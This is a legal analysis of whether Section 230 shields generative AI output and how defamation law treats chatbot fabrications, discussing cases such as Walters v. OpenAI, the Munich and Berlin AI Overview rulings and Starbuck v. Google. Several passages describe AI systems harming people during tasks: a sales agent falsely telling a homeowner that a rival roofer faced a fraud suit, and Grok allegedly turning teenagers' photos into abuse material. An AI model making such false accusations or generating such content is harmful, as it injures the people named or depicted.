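A chatbot company probably qualifies as a provider of an "interactive computer service". During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that the statute's definitions extend to software that picks, chooses, analyses or digests content, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

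Whether a lawsuit treats a company as a publisher depends on the claim. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen explained that judges look at the duty the company allegedly broke. If the company could meet that duty only by monitoring what other people post, Section 230 bars the claim. A defamation suit treats the company as a publisher, but a TCPA suit against the roofing firm does not, because the firm's duty is to get consent before its agent calls, whatever the agent says. Some people harmed by chatbots sue over the system's design instead, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks these claims are more likely to survive the early stages of a case.

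The remaining condition is the hardest to apply to generated output. Because the definition of a content provider includes the words "in whole or in part", two parties can both be content providers for the same sentence. A company that shares responsibility for creating a sentence cannot treat it as entirely someone else's. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), an overview for Congress, describes the resulting immunity as limited and not covering information a service itself developed.

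Section 230 also does not apply to some areas of law, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Even a successful defence would therefore not dispose of a copyright claim over a generated song.

Congress wrote the sentence in response to a 1995 New York case. Prodigy, an early online service, ran message boards that received more than 60,000 postings a day, and it deleted some messages as offensive or in bad taste. A state court held that this made Prodigy a publisher, legally responsible for a libel it had failed to delete. CompuServe, a competitor that had no chance to review material before it went online, had escaped liability in a similar case. A service could therefore protect itself by not moderating. Congress wanted services to remove offensive material without becoming responsible for everything they missed.

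The case for protecting services that filter users' posts applies only weakly to a chatbot's own statements. A chatbot's provider, like a forum's, cannot read every statement before users do. But Prodigy was held liable for a user's post because it filtered content, whereas a chatbot's provider would not avoid liability by leaving its model unfiltered. Under ordinary defamation law, a false answer exposes the provider to a claim either way, and a good filter reduces the number of false answers.

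### The material contribution test

Read literally, "development" could eliminate the defence, because every website does something to the material it displays. The leading answer is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. Subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and their preferences on the same points, mostly by choosing from drop-down menus. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to decide which listings people saw. Two fair-housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination.

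Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for eight of the eleven judges, considered each part of the site separately. Roommates.com had written the questions, so Section 230 gave it no protection for them. Subscribers had supplied the answers, but the site had required them and limited the choices, so it was partly responsible for developing them. The search system also lost protection because the site had designed it to hide listings based on those answers. The site kept its protection for the "Additional Comments" box, where subscribers could write anything. Some wrote openly discriminatory comments there, but the site had neither asked for them nor changed them.

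The court held that a service "develops" information when it contributes materially to what makes the information allegedly unlawful. Merely improving or organising the content is not enough. An ordinary search engine does not develop a racist query, because it provides "neutral tools" that people can use lawfully or unlawfully. An editor who corrects a user's spelling or trims a message also keeps the protection. But an editor who deletes "not" from a user's statement that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the deletion makes the message libellous.

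Roommates.com also argued that each subscriber published the profile by pressing the last button. Judge Kozinski replied that a projectionist presses the last button before a film appears but is not the film's sole producer. A chatbot's user is in a similar position, since the user's request prompts the answer but does not determine everything in it.

The court described a content provider as someone responsible for "the offending content", although the statute refers only to "information". This wording shifts the focus to the unlawful part of a text. It helps a search engine, which arranges a whole page of results without adding the libel in one of them, but not an AI provider whose model added the false accusation.

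Judge Margaret McKeown and two colleagues dissented from the ruling on profiles and searches. She argued that Congress had meant to protect collecting, sorting and searching other people's information, and that the majority had rewritten the definition of a content provider. She worried that services would no longer know where their protection ended. The majority tried to limit that uncertainty by telling judges to resolve close cases in favour of the website.

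After the defence failed, the court sent the discrimination claims back to the trial judge. The defendant still won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover people's choice of roommates.

### The case that the output is the provider's own

Justice Gorsuch's remarks in *Gonzalez* are the best-known judicial comment on the question. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Gorsuch reasoned that a search engine keeps its protection when it picks, chooses, analyses or digests content, and that a company becomes a content provider only by doing more. He observed that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which would go beyond those activities and so would not be protected.

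Justice Gorsuch was restating what he took to be the argument of the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, and asked him to "assume that's right" so that they could turn to YouTube. The remark was part of one justice's question, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Still, Gorsuch identified a weakness in the idea of neutral tools, since a program can apply the same rules to everyone and produce something that nobody gave it.

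Volokh's argument is more complete. A model can produce an accusation of a crime that appears nowhere in the text it learned from, so Volokh sees no earlier speaker to whom the company can point. But a model may also repeat an accusation from a website, and Volokh accepts that a program that accurately restates or summarises existing material may still be protected.

He next argues that the company is responsible for the accusation, at least in part, because it made and distributed the program that composed it. But nobody at the company chose the words or could have predicted them. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, raises the possibility that the chatbot is a separate content provider and its maker only the host. She quotes Jess Miers, a law professor, who rejects this idea because developers keep tight control over their systems. The statutory definition is also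 an obstacle to it, since the definition covers a "person or entity" and a model is software that a company runs.

Partial responsibility for content is enough to lose the Section 230 defence. The Ninth Circuit narrows this rule by requiring that the provider contribute materially to what makes the content unlawful. Volokh argues that a provider meets even this stricter requirement when its model assembles a libel, because the false statement is what makes the output unlawful.

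He adds a reason based on the law's purpose. If Alan libels Betty on his blog, Section 230 protects the company that hosts the blog, but Betty can still sue Alan. If a chatbot's provider had the same protection for a libel that its model invented, Betty would have nobody to sue, because the person who asked an innocent question has done nothing wrong. Readers may also give a chatbot's statement more credit than an unknown blogger's. Former congressman Chris Cox, the Republican co-author of Section 230, reached the same conclusion in 2023, saying that the law would be no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. His view carries weight as evidence of the drafters' intent, but judges have to apply the text that Congress passed.

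### The case that the output comes from others

Defenders of Section 230 protection for chatbots argue that a model's output derives from information provided by others, because the model learned from text that millions of people wrote. Volokh objects that human writers also learn their words from others, and that someone who copies each word of a libel from a different web page is still responsible for the libel. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, made the same objection in February 2026 and added that the defenders' argument should fail where the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Section 230 concerns *information*, and the accusation is new information even if every word in it came from someone else.

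Those who argue that Section 230 protects AI providers also rely on the user's part in the answer. Miers, then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that a model's output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide". GZERO Media reported that she expected the argument to be hard to win in court. The argument is persuasive when the user asks for the unlawful statement. But if a homeowner asks whether a named roofer is reliable and the model answers with an accusation of fraud, the user did not supply that accusation. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* makes the broader point that neither the user nor the chatbot can count as the sole speaker. This is a problem for the provider, which can lose the defence if it is even partly responsible for the content.

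Another argument is that the model handles every request in the same way. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), noted that some courts do not hold a company responsible for what a "content neutral" algorithm produces from a user's input. Those cases, though, concerned algorithms that organised or matched what users had posted, where neutrality shows that the service did not shape somebody else's message. If the algorithm writes the message, treating all users alike does not make another person the author.

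The argument closest to the statute's text relies on the word "digest". If Congress extended the defence to providers of software that analyses and digests content, it can hardly have meant that digesting content destroys the defence. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar point about organising content in *Gonzalez*, saying that judges do not usually read a statute to defeat itself. Schnapper replied that the list of functions only defines who counts as a software provider. A digest is a shorter version of something that exists, so the argument is much stronger for faithful summaries than for invented content.

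Miers no longer defends the broad position. In Brown's article, she says that chatbots express their developers' editorial framing, so the developers are at least partial creators and fall outside Section 230. She favours a new immunity designed for generative AI, and thinks liability is hard to justify when a company took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them.

### Five answers about one roofer

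Suppose a homeowner, or someone with a grudge, uses a chatbot to write about Hale Roofing, an imaginary company that has never been sued for fraud.

| Type of output | What other people provided | What the chatbot produces |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A review site carries the sentence "Hale Roofing faced a fraud suit" | The same sentence, with a link |
| Faithful summary | Several reviewers accuse Hale of fraud at length | "Several reviewers accuse Hale of fraud" |
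| Mistaken merger | One page lists Hale's services; another reports a fraud suit against Hall Roofing | "Hale faced a fraud suit" |
| Invention | Nothing anywhere about fraud | "Hale faced a fraud suit in 2019" |
| Dictation | The user types "Hale cheats pensioners" and asks for a post saying so | "Hale cheats pensioners" |

The quotation should fall within Section 230 on either argument. Volokh compares it with the snippets that search engines display, and the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) that Google was not liable for reproducing such text. In *Roommates.com*, however, the Ninth Circuit said that an editor keeps the protection only if the original writer provided the material for publication online. A provider might therefore lose the defence if its model repeats a sentence from a leaked private letter, even though another person wrote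 it.

The faithful summary probably qualifies too, since the accusation was already in the reviews and condensing them does not make it more false. But Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns platforms that a summary of user reviews may count as new content. Small changes in wording can also matter. If the chatbot writes "Hale committed fraud" without attributing the claim to reviewers, it changes how readers understand the claim, like the editor who deleted the word "not".

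When a model joins two accurate source pages into a false and defamatory answer, the provider has contributed everything that makes the answer defamatory. The material contribution test should therefore deny it the Section 230 defence, however many words the answer borrows from those pages. Techdirt reported that a Munich court treated a similar error in Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content under German law. An American ruling on data brokers supports the same conclusion. According to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026), a judge held that LiveRamp, which sold files on individuals, was the content provider of those files because it was partly responsible for creating them.

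The case against Section 230 protection is clearest for the invented accusation. Nobody else has made it, so the provider could name only the homeowner as its source, and the homeowner only asked a question.

The provider has a strong defence when a user dictates an accusation and the model does roughly what a word processor does. The Ninth Circuit used this reasoning to explain why a dating site was not liable for a false profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, since a prankster had supplied the falsehood using the site's neutral tools. But a chatbot that turns "Hale cheats pensioners" into a vivid story about a widow who lost her house has added a false factual claim of its own. Section 230 could then protect the provider from liability for the user's accusation but not for the added claim.

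Images complicate the distinction between the user's part and the model's. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. If the allegations are true, a user supplied a lawful photograph and a request, and the model made the unlawful part. Under the material contribution test, the user's bad intention does not negate the model's contribution, because both can be responsible.

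### The rulings so far

Federal trial judges in northern California have ruled in the main cases on generative tools, all at an early stage. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the case can continue. Most of the cases concern advertising on Meta's platforms.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used his likeness to promote fraudulent investments. Meta's advertising system had allegedly changed how the advertisements looked so that more people would respond. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage because it was a question of fact whether Meta had contributed enough to the advertisements to lose its protection.

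*Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) reached the opposite result because the AI was used for a different purpose. X had used it to moderate content, and the judge held that the company did not lose its protection by doing so, adding that no authority supported the contrary view. The result fits the law's purpose because Congress wanted services to decide which posts to remove, and the claim did not concern anything the AI had written for the public.

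In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg decided two cases on the same day about nearly the same fraud. Criminals advertised on Facebook and Instagram to persuade people to buy obscure Chinese stocks. In this kind of fraud, known as a pump-and-dump scheme, the organisers sell their own shares once the buying has raised the price. Law professor Eric Goldman describes both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

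The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. An advertiser who promised huge weekly returns would get back many advertisements with additional language predicted to work. Judge Seeborg accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording, but concluded that it was "still the creation of Meta" and let the case proceed.

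In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam investment advertisements widely. Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claims because the scammers alone had chosen the false content and Meta's distribution tools were neutral. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, attributed the ruling to the lack of any allegation that Meta had co-created the advertisements.

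The two rulings draw a usable line between generating content and distributing it, though not every court agrees that Section 230 protects distribution. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, denied Section 230 protection for an algorithm that had recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

*Bouck* bears directly on chatbots. Goldman suggests that, on one reading, Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model produces, as opposed to text it repeats from its sources or its user. The argument against a chatbot's provider can be stronger than the one against Meta, because the scammers gave Meta's tool a fraudulent message to elaborate, while a person who asks an innocent question gives the chatbot nothing false. *Bouck* is weak precedent, however, because it is a trial judge's ruling on unproven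 allegations, and other judges do not have to follow it.

The plaintiffs also lost in the end. On 11 June 2026 Judge Seeborg dismissed their case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many state-law class actions over securities fraud. To defeat Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped create the false statements. That argument made their case about false statements that lead people to buy shares, which the Act covers. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar suits in July.

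The problem in *Bouck* is specific to securities law, but plaintiffs in other fields face a similar one. After they establish that the output is the company's own statement, they still have to prove every element of a claim based on that statement, including any fault the law requires.

### A defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial

People often call Section 230 an "immunity", which can mean either immunity from suit or a defence to liability. A defendant with immunity from suit does not have to stand trial, whether or not they broke the law. A defence to liability is a reason the defendant should win, but a court may not accept it until the end of the case.

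The Ninth Circuit chose between these meanings on 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*. Thousands of lawsuits by states, school districts and individuals allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. The trial judge had allowed many of the claims to continue, and Meta appealed immediately. A party normally has to wait for the final judgment, unless the ruling conclusively settles an important question that is separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Meta argued that its right to avoid a trial would be worthless after the trial.

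Judge Nguyen held that Section 230 gives no right to avoid trial. Meta's best textual argument relied on a later subsection under which "No cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. She read this as a rule about which law prevails, and doubted that Congress had added immunity from suit through what its own report called "minor modifications". She observed that when Congress wants to give such immunity, it does so explicitly, as it has in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

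The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the result absurd and contrary to the statute's text and goals. The decision is in some tension with *Roommates.com*, in which the same court said that in close cases websites should be spared "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The two decisions are compatible, since a trial judge can still dismiss a suit early under Section 230. But if the judge wrongly refuses, the company can no longer appeal immediately unless the judge permits it. Meta had asked for permission to appeal an earlier ruling, and the judge had refused.

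It is harder to tell who provided the information in a generative AI output than in a message board post, which usually shows which user wrote it. To find out whether a model repeated a source, merged two or invented an accusation, a judge may need the user's request, the pages the system retrieved and evidence about its training. That makes dismissal at the outset less likely. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as already more reluctant to apply Section 230 early when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed to unlawful content. A provider that loses an early motion may have to disclose those records and go through a trial before it can appeal.

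### Chatbots' own answers

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answers. In February 2026, the Daily Journal reported that no court had explicitly extended the law to generative output. On 3 August, Crowell & Moring still described the law's application to generative AI features that evaluate, transform or summarise content as an issue without precedent.

AI companies have seldom asked a judge to decide whether Section 230 covers their models' outputs. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. Ballard Spahr (2024) reported that OpenAI's motion to dismiss relied on the user's knowledge that the statements were false and on warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Neither argument depends on Section 230. OpenAI did list Section 230 as a defence in November 2025, when it answered a suit by the parents of Adam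 Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, but listing a defence in an answer does not require the court to rule on it immediately.

Companies may be cautious about relying on Section 230 partly because they also want to argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects their models' output. A company that calls the output its own expression in a free speech argument will find it awkward to call the same output somebody else's information under Section 230.

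Pending cases could force courts to decide whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a case over false statements by its AI. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action over sexualised images from Grok, in which the parties were still disputing whether the case belonged in California or Texas. Congress could also settle the question. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230.

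Grok also raises a question about services that both host and generate content. When someone posts a fake image on X and another user asks Grok whether it is real, X hosts the post and its owner's model supplies the answer. Lawfare distinguishes the image, which fits the usual pattern of a user's post, from the verification, which the platform itself generates. X could have the defence for the image but not for Grok's mistaken assurance that it is genuine.

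### The business that deploys the model

Section 230 protects a "user" of an online service as well as its provider. If its rival sues, the roofing firm could argue that it was a user of an online AI service and that the model's provider supplied the accusation. The argument is stronger if a court has already held that the provider created the statement, because the provider would then be "another information content provider."

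In *Gonzalez*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person who reposts a video on Twitter counts as a user. Schnapper argued for a narrower meaning that covers a business such as a copy shop whose computers customers use to go online. On his reading, the roofing firm would have no defence. Volokh notes that judges have often read the term more broadly, protecting individuals who copy other people's material into their own posts.

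The firm would still face serious objections. An employee instructed the agent to find customers, and the agent spoke on the firm's behalf, so the firm may be partly responsible for what it said. Someone who shares a post has also seen it and knows that another person wrote it, whereas nobody at the firm saw the sentence about fraud before the homeowner heard it. Finally, Congress was protecting services and users that pass on or screen other people's material, which a sales call does not do.

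If the firm's argument succeeded, only the provider could be held liable, even though the firm chose to let an unsupervised agent talk about its competitors and could have told it not to.

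## "Publication" and "fault": defamation

Even if Section 230 does not protect the company behind the AI agent, the rival roofer still has to prove defamation. Judges developed defamation law for authors, editors and gossips, who choose their words and can check them first. No person chose or checked the words in the agent's sentence about a fraud suit.

### What the plaintiff must prove

A defamation claim requires a false and damaging statement of fact, publication, fault and harm, though the list differs slightly between US states. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) listed two further requirements in Delaware, that the statement refer to the plaintiff and that the recipient understand it is defamatory. A statement is one of fact only if evidence can test it. "He charges too much" is an opinion, while "he faced a fraud suit in 2019" is a statement of fact because court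 records can confirm or refute it.

In defamation law, "publication" requires telling only one person other than the plaintiff, so a private letter or a phone call counts.

The fault that a plaintiff must show depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to show negligence, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show actual malice, a standard that the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A reporter who invents a quotation acts with actual malice, as does an editor who prints a story while seriously doubting that it is true, even if neither feels any spite. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, and when the defendant is a company, that evidence must concern the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication.

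Some elements of defamation are easy to apply to the roofing call. The agent made a false and damaging factual claim about a rival it named, and the homeowner heard it. It is harder to say whether listeners should take a machine's claim as fact, whose statement it was, and who was careless.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint in a case involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that Walters was not a party to the case and that nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl was a board member of the foundation, and Walters was a media spokesperson for it.

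Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case early, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output is not "publication". The judge refused without giving reasons, so the ruling doesn't show what the judge thought of that argument. In May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no disputed fact could change the result.

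*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length the judge's several independent reasons. One was that the output did not state "actual facts" to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. The training data for the version he used also ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl doubted the answer at first and established within 90 minutes that it was false. The judge concluded that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

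Walters also failed to show negligence. He had no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. He argued instead that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence.

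The judge treated Walters as a public figure because his programme drew 1.2 million listeners every 15 minutes, and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company went to great lengths to reduce such errors and that its efforts were "industry-leading". Walters offered nothing to contradict this.

Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. That concession also ruled out the damages that a court may sometimes presume. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

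Walters had a weak case, and Goldman thought that he should never have brought it and that it offers only limited guidance. A plaintiff with a reader who believed the output, a lost contract and an expert witness would present a different case on every point. The reasoning on negligence will probably matter most to later plaintiffs, because it does not depend on who Riehl was. A plaintiff who claims that a model was negligently designed will have to show what a careful designer would have done differently.

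### Warnings and "actual facts"

Companies would like the point about warnings to apply to recipients other than Riehl. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* sets out the argument that defendants can make. Because generative AI is experimental and industry guidance tells people to verify its output before relying on it, the argument goes, no reasonable recipient could understand the output as a statement of fact, which libel requires. Goldman notes that if judges accepted this argument, it would end lawsuits over AI defamation.

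The argument would also protect a newspaper that printed "some of our stories may be wrong" on every front page. Readers already know that newspapers make mistakes, and this has never excused a false report that a named person stole money. Readers learn from a general warning that some statements are false but not which ones, so it gives them no reason to doubt a particular accusation. If a chatbot instead qualifies an accusation with "I found no source for this, and it may be a different company", readers learn something about that accusation, and the accusation becomes a weaker claim.

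General warnings also reach only some of the audience. The homeowner on the phone saw no notice under a text box, and someone who gets a pasted answer by email may not see one either. Walters's case depended on the reader having seen the warnings, knowing that the system invented things, and having a specific reason to think it could not have read the document. Most people who ask about a roofer have at most seen the warnings.

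### Munich: the overview as Google's own statement

In January 2026, when people typed a German publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. It began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers what to do about them. The system had mixed up the publisher with unrelated firms. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

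On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, granted most of the preliminary injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had requested. Under the German Civil Code, someone who suffers an unlawful interference with a protected right, such as a company's reputation, can demand that it stop, whether or not anyone was careless. Because the publishers were not asking for money, the judges did not have to find negligence or malice, or quantify the damage.

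They did have to decide whose statement it was. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm, from an indirect one, who only contributes to it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, placed search engines in the second group. It held that search engines have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without them and they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list. Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews.

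The Munich judges disagreed. An overview doesn't just list pages but answers the question in its own words and under its own headings. Most importantly, this one contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and alone could influence its algorithms, so the statements were Google's. The reasons for limiting search engines' liability also did not apply, because people can use the internet without overviews and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges distinguished a 2013 ruling on Google's suggested search terms on the ground that suggestions help users form a question, while an overview answers it.

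They also argued that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some investigation to expose. The publishers had no claim against the websites, because none of the websites had made the accusation. Volokh made much the same argument about Section 230 and a libel that a chatbot invents.

Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I accepted that users might be able to do so but held that this does not excuse the speaker. German press law already protects people from false headlines even when the article inside corrects them, because many readers see only the front page. An overview is also complete in itself, and this one gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check every link behind it.

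This answers the warnings argument better than anything in the Georgia ruling, though the two rulings do not directly conflict. The Georgia judge asked what a reader in Riehl's position would have believed, while the Munich judges asked what an ordinary searcher, who knows much less, would have believed.

The publishers did not win on every point. They lost on the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true and they had not proved it false. They also lost on a phrase that appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* quotes a company statement describing the case as one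 about "specific and narrow errors".

### Berlin: a new format for search results

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. A perfume company sought an injunction for trade mark infringement and unfair competition because, when people asked for "scent twins" of its branded perfumes, Google's AI Overviews and a related chat feature named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The court rejected both claims.

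EU trade mark law forbids a company to *use* someone else's mark in its own commercial communication, and using a mark requires some control over how it appears. The Berlin judges found that Google had neither steered the content nor presented it as its own. They held that a reasonably observant user sees a "new search result format" that summarises other people's pages, and does not expect Google to write content itself. They thought users would see it this way even if a summary did not expressly refer to its sources. An answer's content depends on which third-party information matches the query, and the perfume company had offered no sign that Google favoured its own advertisers. The unfair competition claim failed mainly because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

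*KI Flash* (2026), by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the decisions do not necessarily contradict each other, since both depend on whether the output looks like the provider's own statement. The facts of the two cases support this, because Google's system had summarised the perfume pages more or less faithfully but had invented the publisher's link to a scam. Using a trade mark is also narrower than making a statement. For example, a newspaper that reports that imitation perfumes exist is making a statement of its own, but it is not selling perfume.

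The finding that Google had no decisive influence on the answers is harder to reconcile with the Munich decision. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers look. The Berlin judgment gives this some support by recording that the system follows set instructions for summarising the pages it retrieves. If third-party pages determine the content, it is also hard to explain a sentence that appears on none of them.

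The best argument for the Berlin approach is that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could greatly expand liability and push companies to remove too much, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from another law firm, warns. It also notes that search engines have long ranked and organised pages automatically, and doubts that putting the result into sentences should change everything. The argument is fair for summaries of what other people wrote, but it does not extend to invented accusations, because the public loses nothing when those are removed.

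Other German courts have mostly leaned towards the Munich court's position. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* cites a Hamburg ruling of September 2025 that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a Hamm ruling of May 2026 that relied on unfair competition law. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that case may be the first to bring the question before it. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but ruled against the surgeon who had sued because the summary was not false, PPC Land reports. Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging, but the Berlin decision complicates that view.

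### *Starbuck v. Google*: who has to know?

An injunction under the German Civil Code does not depend on anyone's state of mind, but a public figure suing for defamation in the United States must prove the defendant's state of mind. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is the first to get such a claim against Google past a motion to dismiss in Delaware.

Starbuck alleges that in December 2023 Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and an employee began corresponding with him. On 8 February 2024 Google merged Bard into Gemini, and later that month the employee told him that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. According to the complaint, Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him between 14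 August and 17 October, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women, raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of these statements is true.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit. Delaware lets a case proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win, which is a lower standard than the federal one. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion with Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, describes the state's rules as unusually permissive. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. So the ruling allows Starbuck to gather evidence but decides none of the new questions.

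Publication was the first point in dispute. A person who asks a chatbot about himself and reads the answer has not shown that anyone else received the statement. Google contended that Starbuck had drawn out at least some of the answers himself, and that this would defeat any claim based on them (Mind Matters, 2025). The argument is sound for answers that only Starbuck saw, but he also alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements and that two people had approached him after reading accusations. Judge Adams found these allegations sufficient for now, while noting that Starbuck's lawyer expected trouble identifying the two people. She also held that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief might therefore have mattered less there than it did in Georgia, though a judge would still ask how a reasonable reader would have understood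 the answer.

She put off the question of warnings, because she did not know what Google had shown to whom.

### The chatbot as a witness

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is the chatbot's own replies to him. According to the complaint, these included statements that Google's AI had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another reply, from Gemini, that described "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" when people asked about him.

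Google replied that Starbuck was being inconsistent in relying on the chatbot's account of its own bias, because his case depends on its tendency to generate false claims about him. Judge Adams thought it possible that the system could examine its own design, had found a bias, and had reported it accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) identifies this "sensational" theory of actual malice as what makes the suit notable. Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), calls these allegations red herrings, because what a defendant's AI outputs about the facts is neither an admission by the defendant nor evidence of the facts.

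Volokh is right because a language model answers questions about itself as it answers any others, by producing likely words. Unless the provider has connected it to records of other people's conversations, it has no count of users, and it can generate an exact seven-digit figure as easily as a round one. Training also doesn't give a model a reliable account of why its engineers made their choices. The wording of a question affects the answer too, and someone who presses a chatbot about hidden bias may get a confession because it fits the conversation.

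Google's own records, such as instructions and training data, can show whether employees set out to harm Starbuck, so the chatbot's confession is not needed to prove it. If the records contain no such evidence, a generated confession should not take its place. If courts accept such confessions, anyone who can coax one out of a chatbot could, in a court with Delaware's low threshold, force its maker to hand over internal documents.

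### Fault after a warning

The letters that Starbuck's lawyers sent are much better evidence. Volokh emphasises the allegation that Google kept publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers actually knew about them, which might amount to actual malice. On this approach, it doesn't matter that nobody chose the words, because the fault lies in people's later decision to leave the system as it was after reading a complaint. That is also a response to the defence, described by Crowell & Moring, that hallucinations involve no human choice and so cannot involve malice.

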